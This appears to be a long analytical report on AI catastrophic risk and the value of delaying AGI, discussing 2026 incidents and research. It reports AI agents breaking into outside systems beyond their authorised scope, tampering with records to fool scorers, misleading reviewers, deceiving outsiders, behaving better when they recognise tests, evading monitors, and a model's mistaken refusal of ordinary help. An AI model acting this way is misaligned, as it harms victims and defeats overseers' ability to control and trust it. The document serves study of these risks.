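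A more capable system with the same fault could be much harder to stop, but the incidents are poor evidence of whether it would have that fault. Newer models have so far done better. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In OpenAI's own test, Astra stayed within its authorised target, where GPT-5.6 Sol often had not. However, the newer Claude models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so researchers cannot tell what those models would do in a setting they believed was real. Anthropic also warns that future models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

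METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The reasoning it examined showed no sign that the agents were trying to deceive their developers. When they discussed tampering with their records, they wrote about fooling the automatic scorer. An agent at AISI tried to deceive people outside the institute, which makes deception of developers easier to imagine, but hiding its conduct from the people running it would be a different and more dangerous failure.

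### Warnings from weaker systems

Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe the summer's incidents as warning shots. In a warning shot, a weak system fails in a way that people survive, and people learn what to fix before a stronger system has the same fault. Time without AGI can therefore reduce the eventual risk as well as postpone it, but only if somebody notices the failure, understands it and changes something.

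Some of the response in 2026 was quick. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. OpenAI paused some of its training and now monitors the chains of thought of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. Both companies are also training models to stop when a task is impossible.

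Earlier warnings had drawn a much weaker response. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' messages and other activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests without its security leaders realising what had been happening. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in its earlier models. The July break-in probably got a stronger response because its victim was another company, which made the attack public. METR now wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones.

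Even when developers take a warning seriously, they may train away the specific behaviour and leave its cause in place. Anthropic still does not fully understand why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. OpenAI's agents wrote down their plans fairly openly, which helped investigators, but that advantage may not last. Mythos 5's notes were already less helpful. In the package incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the notes led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the notes, the same monitor flagged about half.

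## Whether catastrophe could come without AGI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could not stay beyond human control. Several researchers reject the common assumption that only an AGI could do so, and that the worst outcomes therefore cannot happen until somebody builds one. Some worry about a limited system that nobody can stop, and others about a slow decline in which no machine ever escapes.

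### A system that nobody can stop

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that an AI system could threaten human survival without matching people in every field. They define the danger by its effects rather than as superintelligence, because superintelligence includes abilities, such as general wisdom, that a dangerous system might not need. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

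Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent technology, which by definition would transform the whole planet, is physically possible, since there is no reason to think that evolution made humans as powerful as anything could be. Most such transformations would kill us, because people need breathable air, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. They conclude that a prepotent system would probably make the Earth uninhabitable unless its makers took great care to prevent this.

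None of these premises refers to general intelligence. Critch and Krueger compare the danger to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI system that copied itself and used up resources too quickly for people to intervene might be equally hard to stop.

They describe two other abilities that could make a system prepotent, but these are less convincing examples of danger without AGI. One is outperforming the world's best scientists and engineers combined, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. The other is manipulating whole nations, and their example is the part Hitler's words played in bringing about the Holocaust. But Hitler had a human's general intelligence, as well as a party and an army.

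The comparison with a virus is also imperfect. A virus finds everything it needs inside its host, but software needs computers and electricity, which people supply and can cut off. Fast-spreading software could wreck computer networks, but to change the planet it would probably have to run mines, power stations and factories. A system that could do all that would have many of the abilities of an AGI.

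A prepotent technology might not have a single maker. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a group runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks one important ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and the system finds and adopts the algorithm. Neither group meant to build anything so dangerous, and tests of the original system would not have revealed the problem.

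This last case is an alignment risk, but the argument also covers other risks. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive it, and they include systems that someone releases out of malice. They say they are not trying to show that such a catastrophe is likely, and they considered the systems of 2020 too limited to cause one. The break-ins of 2026 make the early steps easier to imagine, since agents entered computers without permission, but people could still stop those agents. Catastrophe from a narrow, self-copying system is therefore possible in principle, but there is little evidence that it is close.

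### General ability from limited services

Drexler's comprehensive AI services would provide general ability without any general system. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems will in time be able to perform the tasks that people do now. The research and development that produces AI is itself a collection of tasks, so AI will automate that as well, and the technology will then help to improve itself. The result is a supply of services that covers everything people want done, including the creation of new services.

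Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that does a limited job with limited time and resources. A superhuman translation service, for example, would stop at the end of the text. These limits matter because the usual story of an AI system seizing power depends on an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. Another computer would always help with that goal, but it would be of little use for translating a contract by noon.

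Drexler thought that developing AI as a collection of services was safer than building an AGI agent, but his argument also implies that the world could acquire every dangerous ability of an AGI without anyone building one. He lists disruptive, seductive and addictive services among the risks. He also says that the conditions for preventing a collection of services from behaving like an agent need further study.

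Most of these risks arise when AI systems do exactly what people ask, so they are not alignment risks. The exception is a collection of services that begins to pursue a goal nobody chose, which would be an alignment failure, though it might be hard to say which service had failed. However, this kind of failure requires something close to human generality, spread across many systems as in a patchwork AGI.

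The technology has only partly followed Drexler's model. Developers now sell one model for a huge variety of tasks, and some of the agents in the 2026 incidents worked for days and collected passwords, which is not bounded behaviour. Drexler argued that AGI agents would offer no compelling value over services. That may be true for a hospital that wants its scans read, but it is less obviously true for an investor who wants to get richer and doesn't care how, because an agent that can look for its own opportunities would save him from deciding which services to buy.

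### Damage that builds up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

The accumulative argument starts from the local harm that many separate AI systems cause. Because economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another, damage to one spreads to the others. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have survived makes the whole system collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that matter little individually add up to serious harm.

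She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos are so common that reasonable public debate is almost impossible. Criminals break into homes through internet-connected fridges and mirrors, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI cuts off electricity on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

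Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread. But societies recovered from it, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent, which it would have to be to count as an existential catastrophe.

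The scenario also depends on a very large trigger. A blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for a society with honest media and full employment, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributes. The blackout would presumably shut down many of the AI systems too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's account, among others, for assuming that AI advances uninterrupted while people lose power. A society with failing electricity grids and collapsing markets might be unable to keep building data centres, so the damage could slow the AI development that caused it.

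Little of this requires AGI. Faked videos, mass surveillance and AI-assisted hacking already exist. The unemployment is different. In the scenario, new jobs fail to appear at scale partly because AI systems take over their own maintenance and even creative work. Without that unemployment, society would be in a much stronger position when the power failed.

Little of this accumulating damage is alignment risk, either, because the forgers, spies and hackers mostly misuse AI that does what they want. Kasirzadeh argues for central control, similar to the rules on nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe from superintelligence. For accumulating damage, she recommends many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find.

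The harm that feeds and benefit systems do to people today is the kind Kasirzadeh has in mind, but it is not evidence that such harms compound until society collapses. She accepts that this process would be hard to track, and she wants researchers to use simulations and look for early warning signs. The hypothesis will be difficult to test until somebody says where the threshold lies, because a run of bad years would seem to support it and a run of good years could be one of the temporary recoveries it allows for.

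### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose power without a blackout or other trigger. The paper argues that institutions serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions can't function without human work. If AI does that work instead, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so.

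Their economic argument begins with wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A café sells coffee because people want coffee and have earned the money to buy it. If AI replaces workers, money would no longer flow mainly to people. Competition would push companies to make this change, since a firm whose staff review every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make them easier to replace. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only later, so early wage growth would not show that workers were safe.

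People could become richer and still lose control of the economy. Suppose they command 90 of the economy's 100 units of output today. If output grew to 1,000 units and they commanded 200, the amount they command would more than double, but their share would fall from 90% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

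According to the cultural argument, some ideas spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful ideology might survive without human followers.

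Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. This shows a pattern passing from one model to others, but it is weak evidence for a culture that can continue without people, because Sydney spread only after people found it fascinating enough to write about.

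Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that angers everyone risks a revolution. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states living on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. Tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect, while automated police and better surveillance would make refusal and revolt less likely. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to write the laws and even to find out what the law was.

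Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution would rescue a failing one. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax.

The political step is the least certain. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so a government's source of income does not determine how it treats its people. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments seek their support because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegian officials and soldiers, and that no state has ever been able to do without human workers. That is true, but it also means that no historical case directly tests their prediction.

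The economic step depends on how much authority companies would give up. Drexler's 2019 report argues instead that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company can have AI propose and compare ten sites for a factory and still let its directors choose, because a week's delay does little harm. In share trading, by contrast, a pause of one second may be too long. Competition will probably remove people from the fastest decisions, but it is much less clear that it will remove them from the most important ones.

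Of the four arguments, this one depends most openly on AI being nearly as general as humans. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will rival or outperform people in nearly all cognitive work. If it fell well short of that, displaced workers could move to other jobs, as they did after earlier inventions. The process might begin with weaker systems, but its worst stage needs AGI or an equivalent collection of systems, so the absence of AGI would postpone that stage without preventing the earlier ones.

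Gradual loss of control is also not alignment risk in the usual sense. Kulveit and colleagues write that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. They apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents at once. Much of the remedy it proposes lies outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

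Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking whether the process has begun by measuring AI's share of GDP, the labour share of GDP, and the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI. The labour share had been stable when they wrote, so their case relied on an argument about incentives rather than an observed decline.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

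Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate processes, each with its own limits on speed. They think that most of the benefits and risks come from use, which spreads slowly. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, and they don't show how quickly people will adopt much better systems.

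Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Even a hospital that embraces AI may still need its doctors. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55% more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. This is one wealthy hospital, but its example is a good reason to be wary of predicting job losses from test scores.

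Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AGI is a threshold. *AGI is not a milestone*, which they published in May 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that shares the essay's name, says in its subtitle that no level of capability will lead to sudden impacts. They expect that as AI makes a task cheap, people will move on to work that AI does not yet do. The list of economically valuable tasks would keep changing, and AGI, if it means doing everything on the list, would keep moving further away.

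Narayanan and Kapoor then distinguish capability from power. A very capable AI system may still have no access to a bank account or a power station. Many alignment researchers assume that very capable systems will gain power, and try to ensure that the systems use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent them from gaining it, by giving each system only the access it needs, auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. If they are right, companies will continue to need people, and the main premise of gradual disempowerment does not hold.

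Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a person has to approve every action, the approval tends to become a rubber stamp, or else a less safe competitor wins. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that there are better forms of oversight, that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and that regulation can deal with the rest. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has done well while Uber's unit and Cruise, which took more risks, failed.

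The example of self-driving cars supports Narayanan and Kapoor only up to a point. A crash is visible, and the company may lose its licence, but when citizens slowly lose influence over their government, there is no single event to notice and no obvious company to punish. Narayanan and Kapoor say that social media has gone differently. They also leave out military AI, where the fear of falling behind a rival may be strongest.

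The 2026 break-ins are a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise. Those agents did their damage during developers' own tests, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals and offices did not protect the victims. But the incidents did not refute the case for restricting access, because properly sealed test environments are the sort of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

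Their main policy for catastrophic risks is resilience, or making society better able to withstand shocks and recover from them. They admit that an AI failure at a powerful enough company could bring down civilisation, which is one reason they want power spread more widely. They oppose drastic measures to control superintelligence, which they think would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their objection does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

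*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier technology. Its author nevertheless thinks the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down work on defences. The case for resilience therefore does not depend on whether AI is normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor were wary of some of their new supporters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. The same reasoning applies to people who abandoned the essay's thesis when they saw what Astra could do.

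### How bad it could get

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor their opponents think that society is safe until AGI appears and in danger afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues also share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that aligning individual models will be enough, but they draw a much more pessimistic conclusion.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to lead to better controls, as they did in aviation and food production. Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that each failure could weaken the institutions that would have to respond to the next. Slow adoption makes a sudden collapse of the job market less likely and gives governments more time, but gradual disempowerment could take decades and still end badly.

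The four arguments support catastrophe from AI in general more strongly than catastrophe from misalignment. Without AGI, the most plausible route to mass death is probably deliberate misuse, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. A misaligned system would have to resist the people trying to switch it off, and it is hard to see how it could do so for long without a wide range of abilities. The absence of AGI therefore gives real but incomplete protection against misaligned machines, and much less against people who misuse AI or institutions that neglect those they are supposed to serve.

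Evidence about human supervision could help decide between Narayanan and Kapoor's calmer view and the darker view of Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose a bank's staff review the loans its AI recommends. If they reject some for good reasons and the bank does better as a result, they are doing the kind of work Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But if they approve every loan the AI recommends, the bank is closer to the future Kulveit and colleagues fear.

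## How much safety a year of delay buys

If the absence of AGI keeps the worst misaligned machines away for now, the value of another year without it depends largely on what people do with that year. The argument that delay makes AGI safer has four premises:

1. AGI, or whichever system first becomes dangerous enough, arrives later than it would have.
2. Researchers keep working on safety in the meantime, and they make progress.
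3. Their results still work on the later, stronger systems.
4. Developers use the results.

If any premise is completely false, the delay only postpones the risk. More likely, each premise is partly true, and the shortfalls compound. Gan assumes a year of research removes about 64% of all later hazard. In his equation, if only half of the knowledge from that research carries over to the systems that matter, the same year removes about 40%. If developers then apply only half of what carries over, it removes about 23%.

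### What a delay delays

When AGI is late because the technical problems are hard, the first premise is true by definition. When developers choose to go slowly, its truth depends on what they slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

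Delaying only the release of new models would delay products without delaying AGI. It would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but it would do little about failures inside AI companies. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

AI also progresses more in a year than it used to. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, safety researchers have roughly half as long to study each level of capability before the next one arrives. Halving the pace would only restore the time they had for each level in 2024.

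### What earlier research produced

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that only about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These counts are rough, but they imply that the technical field doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, each new year would add about a quarter to all the work done before it. That is a large increase in effort, though it won't necessarily improve safety as much.

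The clearest success so far is training from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which came closer to a backflip. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good one. By 2022, OpenAI was using the method to make language models follow instructions, and it is now a standard part of training chatbots.

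The method took about five years to get from a simulated robot to a mass product, so one extra year may be too short for a new idea to mature. Companies also had a commercial reason to adopt it, because it made their models much more useful. Their usefulness probably attracted investment in AI and brought AGI closer, which offset some of the safety benefit.

Research that is more theoretical has had little influence on current systems. In 2016, researchers at MIRI published logical induction, a way for an idealised reasoner to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved. Developers do not use it to train language models, but this is only weak evidence that the work was wasted, since it might still be useful for later systems. Even so, the contrast with human feedback shows that one year of research can contribute far more to safety than another.

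### Alignment research by AI systems

AI systems can now do some alignment research, so a year of work could achieve more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

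Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, chose one to try, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 would close half the gap. Each failure had several benchmarks, and the overall score was zero if any of them did not improve, so an agent could not succeed by exploiting a single test.

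For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but they reduced the failures without eliminating them. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only about a quarter of the gap.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had published work on these failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking about six hours on average. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. The researchers propose that people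 choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

They also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Its best solution raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. That is an impressive reduction, but the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

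The results are good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that people have already identified and learned to measure. They are much weaker evidence about other failures. An undiscovered failure has no benchmark, and a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for days takes a long time to study, however many agents study it. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, which matters because the cheating behind the 2026 break-ins grew during training.

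A monitor also identified cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but a system more strongly driven toward high scores might hide its cheating better.

A subtler problem could arise even if every agent were honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues, argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would know if the research found no solution. But much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a set of tests covers every serious way a system could go wrong, and a mistake in one could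 leave developers confident in an unsafe system. A year of apparently successful research would then make matters worse if it persuaded them to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

### Whether the results carry over

The third premise is the hardest to test, because the systems that matter most do not exist yet. Irving, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind and was later AISI's chief scientist, doubts that evidence from today's models will apply to superhuman ones. He described an early warning in an August 2026 interview with the website 80,000 Hours.

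Around 2022, DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. Researchers then trained it to write poetry as well. It still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems, because the earlier training had not carried over to the new kind of task.

Irving accepts that models more capable than Sparrow may generalise better, for example by understanding that a rule against racism applies to poems too, but he doesn't think developers should rely on this. He had recently asked one of Anthropic's models about his rental contract, and it refused to help, apparently because it mistook the question for part of a cyber attack. One mistaken refusal is weak evidence about superhuman systems, but it shows that fairly capable models can still apply a safety rule in the wrong place.

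Irving's main argument is that a training method could succeed on every model up to roughly human level and fail soon afterwards. Training rewards good behaviour, so somebody has to recognise it. People can usually do this with today's models, at least with effort. Once a system's work is beyond human understanding, they no longer can, and training may start rewarding work that only looks good.

Developers hope to solve this with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. In one version, two systems debate a question and a person judges which is right, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Irving recalls that Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers.

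Dishonest debaters repeatedly succeeded by giving a long, complicated argument that was false, but in which neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Researchers had found and fixed earlier flaws in the debate format, but Irving says they still have no good solution to this one. The experiment used people, so it does not show that AI debates would fail in the same way. Current models cannot test this properly because their arguments fall apart after a few exchanges.

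One reason for optimism is that developers mostly train models on tasks that take a week or a month at most. A model trained this way might never learn to carry out a plan to take over the world, which would probably take longer. Irving rejected this argument in the interview, where it was attributed to Rohin Shah, a former colleague at DeepMind. A plan that lasts for years may consist of parts that each take less than a week, including writing the plan itself, so a system that could do each part and correct its own mistakes might manage the whole.

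Even when a method seems to work on a new model, the test may be misleading. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

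But the training also made the model more likely to mention in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. When researchers altered the model's reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, and that part could disappear in ordinary use.

Researchers can partly correct for this. When working on the early Opus 4.8 model, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. That helps only if they can detect that awareness, which is easiest when a model writes it down.

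There is fairly good evidence that alignment methods carry over to somewhat larger models of the same general kind, but almost none about whether they carry over to superhuman systems. The value of research done during a delay therefore depends partly on how large the step to those systems is. Researchers may be able to check and repair their methods at each stage if capability rises gradually, but they may have to rely on methods they have never tested at the new level if it rises suddenly.

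### What developers did with extra time in 2026

Developers deliberately delayed some of their training in 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems. In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent evaded restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

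The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a clear case of a developer acting on a safety result at some commercial cost. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay's effect on safety depends on whether OpenAI fixed the fault, and the release of a successor does not show that it did.

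These pauses were too short for much new research. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, two weeks of it would remove about 4% of later hazard. The companies used the time mostly for practical repairs, such as better monitoring and more secure test environments. These repairs could be worth more than two weeks of ordinary research because they address faults that had already caused real attacks. But they protect mainly against familiar kinds of failure.

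In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for a much longer slowdown, though not a complete halt. He says companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his central claim, that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time to advance alignment. He would spend that time on alignment, testing, running the companies more carefully, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

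Amodei argues, in part, that a year of delay is worth more now than it was a few years ago. He thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei compares studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Unlike those models, today's can act as coherent agents and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers can observe the failures they want to prevent.

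This is a reasonable argument for a higher yield, but it doesn't establish how high. Amodei's "greatly reduce" is a judgement unsupported by measurement. That judgement also depends on the third premise, which he and Irving have disagreed about since they worked together at OpenAI. Irving recalls Amodei sketching his view on a blackboard in about 2018, which was that a model trained to behave well would still behave well when made larger. Irving expected a break between human-level and superhuman systems, and he still does.

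Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

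Evaluators of this kind would help test the fourth premise. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that the company chooses what to leave out. An evaluator working inside the company could check whether staff used a new safety method, or whether they spent a supposed slowdown preparing the next model. Evaluators could report that a company had broken a promise, but they could not force it to comply.

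The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) suggests that companies might want a slowdown for selfish reasons, such as saving money in a very expensive race, forming a comfortable cartel, or avoiding stricter outside regulation. The article calls these suspicions natural but still supports a slowdown, noting that governments rightly regulate other industries that can do enormous damage, such as banking and nuclear energy. A company's motives do not determine whether its argument is sound, but they are a good reason to have someone else verify how it uses the time.

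In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. If the probability were fixed, delay would be useless. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts more than he argues. thezvi agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, and he objects that Anthropic is racing to build it and encouraging others to do so.

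Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5, over the one trained to accept failure, supports some of this scepticism, because the research existed and the developer did not use it. Companies have stronger reasons to adopt a safety method that improves their product, as training from human feedback did, than one that makes it slower or less convenient, and a year of delay does not change that by itself.

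### Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

Proposals to slow AI development often include two limits. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. The AI Futures Project suggests 1% a month for each company as an example. A deadline limits how late each stage of development may arrive, because a long delay could let a rival country take the lead. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

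In his scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12, for a total of 30. The hazard ceiling for three leading companies combined is 0.0492 a month, which means a risk of almost 5% in a month spent at the ceiling. Without any safety research, the strongest model would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge must halve that hazard almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling, since six halvings divide it by 64.

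At the yield Gan assumes, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months for each halving. It would reach the ceiling in 17.2 months at the earliest, within the 30-month limit. At half that yield, it would need more than 34 months, so no plan could meet both the ceiling and the limit. Meeting both requires at least 57% of the assumed yield.

Even that is optimistic, because a company that used all its computing power for safety could not develop anything. Gan also describes a plan that would work, in which the company does only safety research for the first year and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

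This plan keeps both promises if the yield is at least 69% of the assumed figure. At that yield, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would receive no service for 30 months and, over five years, would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. The plan also requires early knowledge to remain useful. If half of it stopped working as models grew stronger, even the full assumed yield would not be enough.

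A regulator can therefore honestly promise both a ceiling and a deadline only if it can rule out a very low yield, which no regulator can do now because nobody has measured the yield. A regulator could still promise one or the other. If it promised only a ceiling, the length of the delay would depend on the research. Under the rule Gan simulates, in which companies slow down just enough to stay below the ceiling, the delay would be 25 months at half the assumed yield and 52 months at a quarter of it.

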